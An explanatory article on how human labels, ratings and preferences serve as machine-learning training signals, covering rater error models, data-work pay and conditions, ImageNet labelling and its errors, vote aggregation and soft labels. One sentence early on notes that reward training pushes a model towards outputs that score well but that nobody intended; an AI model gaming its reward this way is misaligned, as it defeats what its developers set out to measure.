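# Human judgements and perceptual skills as training signals for machine learning

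## What a training signal is, and how a judgement differs from other data

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program's behaviour comes from examples and scores instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, for instance, developers collect many messages that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", and a procedure adjusts the filter until its output agrees with the marks. These marks are human judgements. Developers also use judgements about what a photograph shows, which two images look alike, which of two chatbot answers is better, and whether a legal memo is sound. People often claim that this practice gives machines human capacities, or that it gives them human values. Whether either claim is true depends on what a person contributes to training, which is easiest to see from the arithmetic.

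### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the text of an online comment, and computes an output, such as a score from 0 to 10 for how harsh the comment is. Training sets the weights. A toy model might have a single weight, *w*, and compute harshness by multiplying the number of insults in the comment by *w*. The weight starts at 1, so a comment with two insults scores 2. A rater (a person whose judgement the developer collects) gave the same comment a 6.

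The loss is a number for how far the output lies from the target. A common choice is the squared difference, here (6 − 2)² = 16. Calculus then shows how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. At *w* = 1 the slope is −16, which means that raising the weight lowers the loss. The training procedure takes a small step in that direction:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope of the loss

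With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the comment now scores 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. After more steps, the weight settles near 3, where the model's score matches the rater's.

Large models are trained by the same procedure, with billions of weights and a great many examples, and the weights end up at values where the total loss is low. In the toy case, if a second rater gives the same comment a 4, the squared loss pulls the model's score towards 5, which neither rater chose. When the answer is a category rather than a number, the model computes a probability for each category, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's answer. If the rater said "cat", the loss is about 1.6 when the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 when it gave 0.8. The target can also be a soft label, which spreads probability over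 several answers, such as 70% cat and 30% fox when seven raters in ten saw a cat and three saw a fox.

Many tasks, such as writing an advertisement for a bicycle, have no single correct output to measure a distance from, but people can still say how good a given output is. For these tasks developers use a reward, which is a score for whatever the model produced. Suppose the model writes two drafts that earn rewards of 8 and 3, for an average of 5.5. The procedure changes the weights so that drafts like the first become more probable and drafts like the second become less so, each in proportion to its reward's distance from the average. A reward carries less information than a correct answer because it only measures how well an attempt did, not what the output should have been. The system therefore has to try many outputs, and training pushes it towards anything that scores well, including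 outputs that nobody had in mind when they designed the scoring.

A training signal is the quantity that the training procedure adjusts a system either to match, like the rater's 6, or to increase, like the reward.

For some tasks, a program can produce the reward. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, gives the example of software. A computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a line of advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write lists of criteria for good work in their fields, which the industry calls rubrics.

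### Records, found judgements and elicited judgements

The training procedure treats a harshness rating of 6 and a temperature of 6 degrees the same way, but the two numbers were produced differently. A record registers an event or behaviour without anyone judging anything. A judgement is somebody's answer to a question about what a thing is, what it is like or how good it is. Found judgements, such as votes, prizes and an editor's acceptance, are ones that people make for their own purposes and a developer gathers later. An elicited judgement exists only because someone asked a person a set question.

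The wording follows *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), in which Spangher, Huang and colleagues built a large dataset of creative preferences entirely from found judgements. They chose that source partly because people learn a field's norms in a similar way. A young academic, for example, sees which papers are accepted and win prizes, and generalises from them.

Most real data do not divide neatly into records and judgements. Even a thermometer reading, about as plain a record as there is, depends on where someone chose to mount the thermometer, and sunlight on the casing will make it inaccurate. It is still a record, because it rises and falls whatever anyone thinks. When a nurse feels a patient's forehead and writes "feverish" on the chart, that entry is a judgement.

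Whether a scraped web page, one that a program has copied from the internet, serves as a judgement or as other data depends more on how developers use it than on the file itself. Developers usually train a language model to predict each next word on the page. The model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the loss is high if the actual next word had a low probability. Used this way, the page is a record of what somebody wrote. If the page is a film review with four stars at the bottom, a developer who uses the stars as a label for the text is using a found judgement. A developer who keeps only the pages that readers recommended is using another found judgement, about the page as a whole.

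A click log records what users did. Users click on the top search result because it is at the top, or to find out what a silly headline means, or by accident, so a developer who reads the click as "this was the best result" has supplied the opinion. A thumbs-up button is different, because the person who presses it knows what it means. If a box appears asking whether the answer was helpful, the reply is an elicited judgement. Spangher and colleagues use a broader category, "community votes", which includes upvotes on stories and jokes but also lists of most-read articles and engagement with news outlets' tweets. A count of readers seems closer to a click than to a vote, because people read many things they think badly of.

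Citations, another of their community votes, are closer to being judgements, because an author who cites a paper has decided that it deserves a mention. But authors cite papers for different reasons, including to credit a method, to fill out a survey of earlier work, to please a reviewer and to attack the paper. Since they aren't all answering the same explicit question, a citation count combines these reasons, and a model that predicts citations well has learned the mixture.

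When a visitor solves a picture puzzle to enter a website, the answer is an elicited judgement, although it looks like a by-product of browsing, because the visitor is answering a set question at the site's request. One well-known system showed visitors words that text-recognition software could not read in scans of old books, and their answers helped to digitise the books. The visitors were not paid, and many presumably did not know that they were labelling data, but a judgement can be elicited without either condition.

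Paid housework is the hardest of these cases to classify. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) follows Salvador Arciga, who collected a headband with a phone mount from a manager in a café, then filmed himself washing dishes and cleaning his kitchen at home for $80 per two hours of footage. Instawork, which hired him and more than 50 others that day, sells such recordings as training data for robots. Each clip had to last between two and fifteen minutes. The footage is made to order and paid for, but it is still a record rather than a judgement, because the camera captures Arciga wiping a stovetop and nobody asks him what he thinks of it.

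Judgements still get into the data. The manager told Arciga to narrate in English or Spanish, so he names his own actions, announcing for example that he is about to use the spray. Reviewers later check the clips. They refused to pay Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a Pasadena couple who do similar work, for a cooking video because steam had blocked the view, and the couple have avoided steamy dishes since. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that Micro1, a Californian supplier with about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries, then annotates its videos so that robots can tell objects, distances and movements apart. The founder of Objectways, another supplier, told Yang that only about half of the footage he receives is usable. When a robot maker trains on a clip of someone wiping a stove, the clip may therefore carry a narrator's description,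 a reviewer's approval and an annotator's labels as well as the recorded movement.

### The person as measuring instrument

When the data are judgements, a person does the measuring. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, take this literally and apply to raters the mathematics that survey researchers and psychologists use for questionnaires and tests. In their basic model, the label a rater gives is a sum:

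label = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

Here *μ* is the true label of the item, and the other three terms are errors with different causes. The term *β* is error caused by the item itself. A blurred photograph will mislead even a careful rater, and so will the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. The term *ρ* is error caused by a rater's lasting tendency. Asked whether a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of broken bones, a rater with medical knowledge says "true" every time, while one without it may say "false" every time. The term *σ* is error that varies by occasion. The same person who says on one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is may get it wrong on another because of tiredness or distraction. Chew and colleagues applied an extended version of the model to a dataset in which several people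 had judged how one sentence bears on another, and found evidence for every source of variation they had proposed. Although the result covers only one dataset and one kind of task, it counts against the common habit of treating all disagreement among raters as random noise.

A thermometer's errors have much the same structure as a rater's, but an engineer can correct them by putting the thermometer in melting ice, where the temperature is known. A rater's answer about Venus can similarly be checked against a reference book. There may be no such reference for whether a comment is hateful or a joke is funny. Chew and colleagues allow for this in a second form of their model, in which the true label itself may differ from person to person, and they offer a test of which form suits a given task better. If there is one true label, a developer should average away the differences between raters,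 but if each rater has their own, averaging destroys what the developer set out to measure.

Unlike a thermometer reading, a person's judgement depends partly on how the question is asked. *SP-10K* (2019), a dataset on which words go naturally together, used a template that asked people how suitable a given noun (such as "soup") was as the object of a given verb (such as "eat"). A different template might well have drawn different scores. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews decades of survey research in which the wording and order of questions changed the answers, more so for opinions than for facts, and in which respondents took shortcuts to finish faster, sometimes by answering incorrectly. The same happens when people label data. In earlier work that the paper cites, raters who judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language on a single screen found hate speech in 41.3% of them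 and offensive language in 40.0%, and both the layout of the task and the order of the two questions affected such results. The paper itself shows that changing the arrangement of the screen also changes the performance and predictions of models trained on the labels, even though the tweets are the same.

Elicited judgements have a large advantage over other kinds of data because a developer can commission them. Found judgements exist only where people happened to vote or award prizes, and they answer those people's own questions. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot's tone suits a nervous learner of English will find no archive of answers and has to commission them. The developer then decides what to ask, about which items and of whom, and each decision affects the signal. A badly worded question yields clean, plentiful data about the wrong thing. Commissioning also means employing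 people, and the terms of employment affect the data because a rater's errors depend partly on fatigue, training and haste.

### The work of rating

Annotators first receive instructions, which a survey form in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) defines as the information on "what and how to annotate". For simple tasks, these can be short. The raters for *SP-10K*, recruited on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, read an explanation of the task and looked at three examples before they began. To check quality, in each batch of 103 questions the researchers hid three whose answers they had already given in the examples. They also had at least eleven people score each pair of words, which produced at least 110,000 ratings for 10,000 pairs.

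Training data for professional work takes more people and more steps to produce. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, spends about 20 hours a week on a project for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers. According to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, her team of 40 writes tasks from fictional case files, such as a request for a social history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. A different team reviews the model's answers, and another fills in further information. A writer whom The Verge calls Katya described a similar Mercor project, in 科技迷M's version of the feature. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. One task took hours. Nobody told her whose model she was training or for what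 purpose. Such secrecy appears to be usual. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that job postings typically leave out the developer's name and that workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders therefore seldom see the exact question behind a commercial dataset.

Recruiters of AI trainers increasingly seek people with specialised skills. The first fluent chatbots depended on thousands of workers hired by firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI to write example replies and score answers. By July 2025, the careers platform Handshake had recruited more than 1,000 trainers in six months, from fields that included music, virology and quantum mechanics, according to Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard students on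 musical composition and with former investment bankers on entry-level finance. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and the experts it seeks include astronomers, psychologists and comedians. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CBS News that its recruits range from chess champions to wine hobbyists, who help models recommend a wine with dinner. Some labelling is done without hiring anyone, as when players of the ESP game, an online guessing game, named the contents of pictures for fun.

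Pay varies widely, and the high figures come mostly from the companies. CBS News gives Mercor's stated average as $105 an hour, with up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for "generalists" who check search output for errors. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports $111 from Mercor's own pages and about $125 from Foody, along with an industry average of $31 that Mercor compiled from job sites. In November 2025 Surge AI was offering startup chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Dagens PS also reports that a recruiter promised 26 euros an hour or more, while workers posting on LinkedIn mentioned rates as low as 3 euros.

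Workers' earnings also depend on how many hours they are paid for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for a 37-hour week, or less than $12 an hour. The sample is small and a union has an interest in the result, but workers on the better-paid platforms describe similar experiences. "Victoria", a communications expert who spoke to the news site Bianet under a changed name, said that her project tripled its workforce and that her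 billed time fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and some days later a supervisor told the workers that it was cancelled. Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queueing time and the misclassification of contractors.

Some of these conditions directly affect the data. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had no adequate training. Victoria described a client who drastically cut the time per task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the guidelines kept changing and team leaders ignored questions about them. Katya, afraid of losing another job,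 joined a project that started on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. In the terms of Chew and colleagues, such hurry and exhaustion add to *σ*, and changing the guidelines halfway through means that raters answer different questions in the two halves of a dataset. These are workers' reports, and neither the survey nor Bianet measured how accurate the resulting labels were, but a rater is probably less reliable at midnight than at ten in the morning.

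Companies also watch for raters who put in too little effort. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, which also serves to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. A spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing this. For the developer, this is worse than a careless answer, because the label comes from another model but looks just like a person's in the dataset.

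Raters in all this work respond in six broad ways. Bodily reactions differ from the others because a glance or a brain signal is, strictly speaking, a record, and becomes evidence of a judgement only when somebody interprets it.

| Kind of judgement | What the person does | Example | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Says what is there | Names the animal in a photograph | A label or a soft label |
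| Similarity | Says how alike things are | Picks the odd one out of three images | Choices that imply distances between items |
| Bodily reaction | Reacts without stating anything | Looks longer at one part of a picture | Response times, gaze positions, brain activity |
| Preference | Picks the better of several things | Chooses between two chatbot answers | Comparisons, or a reward derived from them |
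| Expert assessment | Applies the standards of a field | Grades a legal memo | Scores, corrections or written criteria |
| Moral judgement | Says what is right or wrong | Decides whether a lie was excusable | Verdicts or ratings |

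## Naming what is there: identification labels

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection for research on image recognition, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in all. An image classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for every name on a fixed list, which for CIFAR-10 is ten names, from airplane to truck. Training adjusts the classifier to match raters' labels, and afterwards it can compute probabilities for pictures that nobody has labelled.

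In this arithmetic, "frog" is only a position on the list, and the classifier learns whatever patterns of pixels go with the pictures that people put there. If people also put toads there, the classifier will label toads as frogs and still score well on a test that the same people labelled. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right, and developers need another way to check them.

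### Agreement in place of truth

Von Ahn and Dabbish describe their ESP game, which went online in August 2003, in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. The game paired strangers at random and showed both of them the same picture. The players could not communicate. Each tried to guess what the other was typing, and when they had both typed the same word, they scored points and moved on to the next picture. They had two and a half minutes for a set of 15 pictures. In one example, a player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the partner types "handbag" and then "purse", so "purse" becomes a label for the picture.

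Two strangers had only the picture in common, so describing it was the easiest way to match, even though the rules didn't require it. The game accepted the word "purse" because two people had typed it independently, and nobody checked whether the picture contained one. The word then became "taboo" for that picture, so later pairs could not use it and had to find less obvious labels. The designers could also require several pairs to agree before the game accepted a label, although the first version required only one pair.

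In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. The average pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that, at that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could give one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. They also showed 20 labelled pictures to 15 people who had not played. For a typical picture, these people said they would use five of the six labels to describe it to someone who could not see it. They thought 1.7% of the labels had nothing to do with the picture.

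Google licensed the game and launched it as Google Image Labeler in August 2006. Within a month, some players were typing words such as "carcinoma" and "congenita" whatever the picture showed. Players could see their partners' answers at the end of each round, so the habit spread, and people who shared it matched easily. Von Ahn and Dabbish had anticipated that a large group might agree to type "a" for every image, and had proposed random pairing and pre-recorded partners as defences. Google eventually filtered the words out. A match meant that two players expected the same word, usually but not always because it was true. Honest players could also match on a mistake, for instance if both took Saturn for Jupiter. Researchers at Microsoft built a program that played without access to the picture, by predicting the next label from the existing ones.

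Google closed the game in 2011. In 2016 it relaunched Image Labeler in a plainer form, in which users mark whether each image in a set is in the right category.

### How ImageNet's makers labelled it

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that became the standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers, already relied on yes-or-no questions of this kind. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges those meanings in a hierarchy. For each category, the researchers collected candidate pictures from image search engines. To find whippets, they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated their queries into languages such as Chinese and Dutch. Workers on Amazon Mechanical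 Turk then saw the candidates beside a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained an example of the category.

Some categories needed more votes than others. It might take five voters to settle whether a picture shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer to settle whether it shows a cat. The researchers therefore had at least ten people vote on each picture in an initial sample from each category, and used the results to estimate the probability that a picture belonged to the category, given its votes. For each remaining picture, they added voters until that probability passed a threshold.

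The annual ImageNet competition used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.28 million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures, each with one label. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. But the workers had answered "Is there a whippet in this picture?", which is easier than "What is in this picture?" A worker could correctly answer yes even if the whippet was lying on a sofa that filled most of the frame.

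Other projects adjusted the number of raters to suit the task. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) used the majority answer of seven untrained internet users for each proposed label. When Google's own trained annotators did the checking, it used three for difficult categories, such as ginger beer, and one for easy ones. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a dataset of everyday scenes, recorded which of 91 categories each picture contained, so the main danger was missing something. It asked eight workers about each picture and pooled their answers, and the pooled list missed fewer objects than any single expert did. However, pooling also puts one worker's false sighting on the list.

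### Volunteers and specialists

Some names require knowledge that an ordinary internet user lacks. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) gives the example of telling a violin from a viola, and recommends training and testing workers before they make such fine distinctions.

Another solution is to ask only about what an untrained person can see. Volunteers on the Galaxy Zoo website look at a picture of a galaxy and answer a series of questions, such as whether it is smooth or has features, how many spiral arms it has and how tightly they wind. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) presents Cosmic Dawn, an edition of the project that covers over 45,000 images and involved more than 10,000 volunteers.

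Species are harder to label, because animals that look nearly identical can be unrelated. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved a similar appearance. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. For other animals they consulted iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified photographs. They also cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better for fine distinctions than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

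Labelling tumours requires specialists from the start. A radiologist may use a five-point scale to grade how malignant a lesion looks on a breast scan, and a biopsy can later check that grade. But a pathologist has to identify the biopsied tissue under a microscope, so the reference is another expert's judgement. When nobody biopsies a lesion, a developer may have only several doctors' readings, which may conflict.

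### Combining several raters' labels

The simplest way to settle a conflict between labels is a majority vote, which gives every rater equal weight. Suppose three people look at a photograph of an animal that is either a wolf or a dog, with each equally likely beforehand. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says wolf. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say dog, so the majority label is "dog".

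Now compare how probable these three answers would be in each case. If the animal is a wolf, the good rater was right and the other two were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is a dog, the good rater was wrong and the other two were right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of a wolf is therefore

0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

although the majority said dog. The starting odds matter too. If nine in ten of the animals in the collection were dogs, the same answers would leave the probability of a wolf at only about 0.31.

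This calculation needs the raters' accuracy, which a developer usually does not know, because measuring it seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for patient records, in which several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of short videos with labels for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, breaks the procedure into steps. For the wolves and dogs, it would run as follows:

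1. Guess the label of every picture from the raters' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater departed from them.
3. Recalculate the labels, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

In the full statistical version, the intermediate labels are probabilities. A picture with a 0.8 probability of showing a wolf counts as 0.8 of a wolf and 0.2 of a dog when the procedure calculates the error rates. Each rater also has a separate error rate for each true category. If a rater often calls a wolf a dog but never calls a dog a wolf, her "wolf" labels are strong evidence and her "dog" labels are weak evidence.

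The procedure works because careful raters tend to agree with one another across many pictures, while someone who clicks at random agrees with others only by chance. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a mathematical example in which most raters are spammers. In this example, majority voting never converges to the true labels, however much data is collected, while the Dawid–Skene estimate converges to them exponentially fast.

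The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, given the true label. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 is wrong if the two people who said "dog" both said it because the animal was wearing a collar. A mistake that most raters share is worse. If every amateur mistakes sidewinders for horned vipers, their answers will agree, and the one herpetologist who disagrees will look unreliable. The method also assumes that each item has one true label, which is reasonable for a wolf but much less so where people disagree over values.

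### Keeping the disagreement

A combined label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or nearly tied. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) kept the full distribution of votes in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers to classify the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which are so small and blurred that people often disagree about them. Each person chose one of ten category names for each of 200 pictures, with an obvious picture after every 20 to check attention. The researchers excluded 14 people who failed too many of these checks. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture.

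The votes for each picture make a soft label, and the loss compares it with the model's probabilities:

loss = −Σ (share of people who chose the name) × log(model's probability for the name)

Soft labels penalise a model for being nearly certain about pictures that people disagree on. If 70% of people call a picture a cat and 30% call it a fox, the soft label records those proportions. A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 then has a loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. If the label were simply "cat", the losses would be 0.36 and 0.01, and the nearly certain model would do better.

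Peterson and colleagues trained eight designs of neural network on these soft labels, and on ordinary single labels for comparison. The soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less familiar pictures, where a zebra counted as a "horse" and an ibex as a "deer". The probabilities changed more than the accuracy did. On the less familiar pictures the loss fell by 38%, and on the held-out CIFAR-10 pictures the networks became much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right. The researchers also report better resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to make a classifier fail.

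Some of this might come from softening the labels in any way. To test this, the researchers compared human soft labels with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. A VGG network trained on the human labels predicted people's votes better than one trained with mixup, with a loss of 0.34 compared with 0.47. The two were nearly level at predicting the ordinary labels, with losses of 0.21 and 0.20.

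Later work has raised two further doubts. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises studies of soft labels for not systematically comparing them with label smoothing, which requires no extra annotation. Label smoothing gives the labelled answer a probability of, say, 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other names. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that when dozens of people vote on a picture, the most popular answer sometimes differs from the original label. A model trained on the votes may therefore be more accurate because it learned from better answers rather than because the labels were soft. The paper still found that models trained on human soft labels followed human uncertainty more closely than models trained on single labels, and much more closely than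 those trained on soft labels from an algorithm.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends soft labels on principle, arguing that if people draw the boundaries of a category differently, the correct target is the spread of their answers, which a single label approximates poorly. That seems right where the aim is to predict how people will see a picture. The evidence that soft labels improve accuracy is weaker, and they are expensive. Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50, or about $3,900 in total for 10,000 pictures. At that rate, labelling the 1.28 million training pictures of the ImageNet competition would cost about half a million dollars, and probably more, because choosing among 1,000 names takes longer than choosing among ten.

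### Wrong labels, crowded pictures and the list itself

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a trained model to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It was 0.54% in CIFAR-10 but 5.85% in CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 categories. The rate was about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million quick sketches.

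Northcutt and colleagues used a model to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916, or 5.8% of the validation set. For 1,428 of these pictures, most workers preferred the label that the model had suggested. For 597 they decided that both labels applied, for 293 that neither did, and for 598 they reached no majority. The true error rate could only be higher, because nobody checked the pictures that the model had not flagged.

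These errors affect comparisons between models. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues tested, but on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. The errors follow patterns, such as confusing one category with a similar one, and a large network has enough capacity to learn them. If the share of mislabelled test pictures rose by just 6%, a network with 18 layers would be more accurate than one with 50 on the corrected labels, while the larger network would still score higher on the original labels.

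Volkov and colleagues rechecked the whole ImageNet validation set with seven annotators they had trained themselves, and found about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect. They counted 8.3% of the pictures as containing something on ImageNet's list of categories but not what the label names, and another 3.8% as containing nothing on the list. The original claim was 99.7% precision, and the difference probably comes mostly from how the annotators were asked. A Mechanical Turk worker who compares a sandy, horned snake with the definition of a horned viper will click yes. Volkov's annotators studied groups of related categories together before labelling anything and revised many of the definitions, so they had a better chance of noticing that another name fitted.

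Even a correct label can be misleading if the picture contains several things. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet categories. A classifier that predicts "desk" gets no credit under the original labels. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually depends on which search query retrieved the picture, and often does not name the most prominent object. They found more than one category in 33.3% of the pictures, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in earlier audits. Part of the difference comes from the labelling instructions. The team at first labelled every object it could find, including a sock that was recognisable only after zooming in. It then switched to objects that stand out at first viewing, because the number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

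Some labelling problems come from the list of names itself. The ImageNet competition has 120 categories for dog breeds, and separate ones for "laptop" and "notebook computer". *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists other problems, including two categories that are both called "maillot" and pictures labelled "mushroom" that belong in the narrower category "agaric". The annotators who worked with Volkov had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. They added marks for imitations and reflections, which the original scheme could not record. All of them were Europeans, and they had to look up some unfamiliar objects online, such as the abaya, a loose robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. A standard classifier trained on the list must divide all its probability among the 1,000 names, so it cannot output "none of these".

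### Models as labellers

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can now name most everyday objects without training on a project's own labels. On the corrected ImageNet labels, Volkov and colleagues measured accuracies of 77.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 77.0% for Qwen3-VL and 74.9% for Gemma 4. The best classifier trained on ImageNet, EVA-02, reached 91.4%. Newer models may well do better.

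However, part of EVA-02's lead comes from having learned to reproduce errors in ImageNet's original labels. Correcting the labels raised the three language models' scores by five to six percentage points, but EVA-02's by only 0.05. On pictures with a single object category whose new label contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model to check human labels. They relabelled 625 of the categories, then picked out difficult pictures on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with the new labels. Annotators reviewed these pictures alongside several suggested labels, without knowing which came from the model. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The check therefore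 revealed many mistakes by trained people, but accepting all of the model's answers would have introduced about as many new ones.

Volkov and colleagues conclude from their experience that a language model alone is now better than untrained crowd workers at this task, and that trained annotators working with a model are better than either. They did not run a controlled comparison of all the arrangements, so this ranking is a practitioner's judgement. Their own annotators accept, edit or reject a model's suggestions. This saves effort and helps them notice objects they would have missed, but it can nudge them towards the model's answer. If a benchmark's labels come from a model, a high score may show only that other models share that model's tendencies.

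Astronomers already use model labels on a large scale. Zoobot, a classifier trained on Galaxy Zoo answers, sorts the easier galaxies and leaves the difficult ones to volunteers, whose answers are then used to train it further. According to *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), Zoobot also supplied the descriptions of galaxy shape in the first catalogue from the Euclid space telescope. It was first trained on 820,000 images and more than 100 million volunteer votes, and the team then adjusted it with 1.56 million labels that volunteers gave to Euclid images in August 2024. The catalogue gives these descriptions only for the brightest and largest galaxies, about 1% of the total, and each one is a prediction of how volunteers would have answered.

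## Judging likeness and sensory quality

A label names what a picture shows, but not what else the picture resembles. If the label is "wolf", the usual loss is the same whether a classifier gives the rest of its probability to "husky" or to "fire engine", although most people would find "husky" a more forgivable mistake. To train a model that places wolves near huskies, researchers can ask people how alike things are. They can also ask how glossy a surface looks, how natural a voice sounds or how musky a liquid smells. People often find such questions easy to answer but their answers hard to explain, so researchers ask for a choice or a number rather than reasons.

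### Choosing the closer patch

Developers of software that compresses or sharpens photographs need to measure how different the result looks from the original. The simplest method is to add up the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The total often doesn't match human judgements. For example, blurring a picture changes the pixel values only slightly but makes it look much worse.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested such measures against 484,000 human choices. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a square patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original, a task psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice. Each choice took about three seconds. Some copies had added noise, blur or compression, and others were produced by software for tasks such as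 colouring pictures or sharpening video. The patches were only 64 pixels wide, partly so that workers would compare textures and edges rather than the meaning of the scene.

Older datasets collected many judgements of a few pictures and averaged them into a "mean opinion score" for each. The largest, TID2013, has 500,000 judgements of 3,000 distorted versions of just 25 images. The new dataset, BAPPS, has about as many judgements but covers more than 160,000 patches, with two judgements per training example and five per test example. It records only the share of people who preferred one copy to the other, not a score for each picture. To compare a model with that share, researchers often look only at which copy the model places closer to the original. A model that places the two copies at almost the same distance then gets the same credit as one that places them at very different distances.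 *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) tries to reduce this problem.

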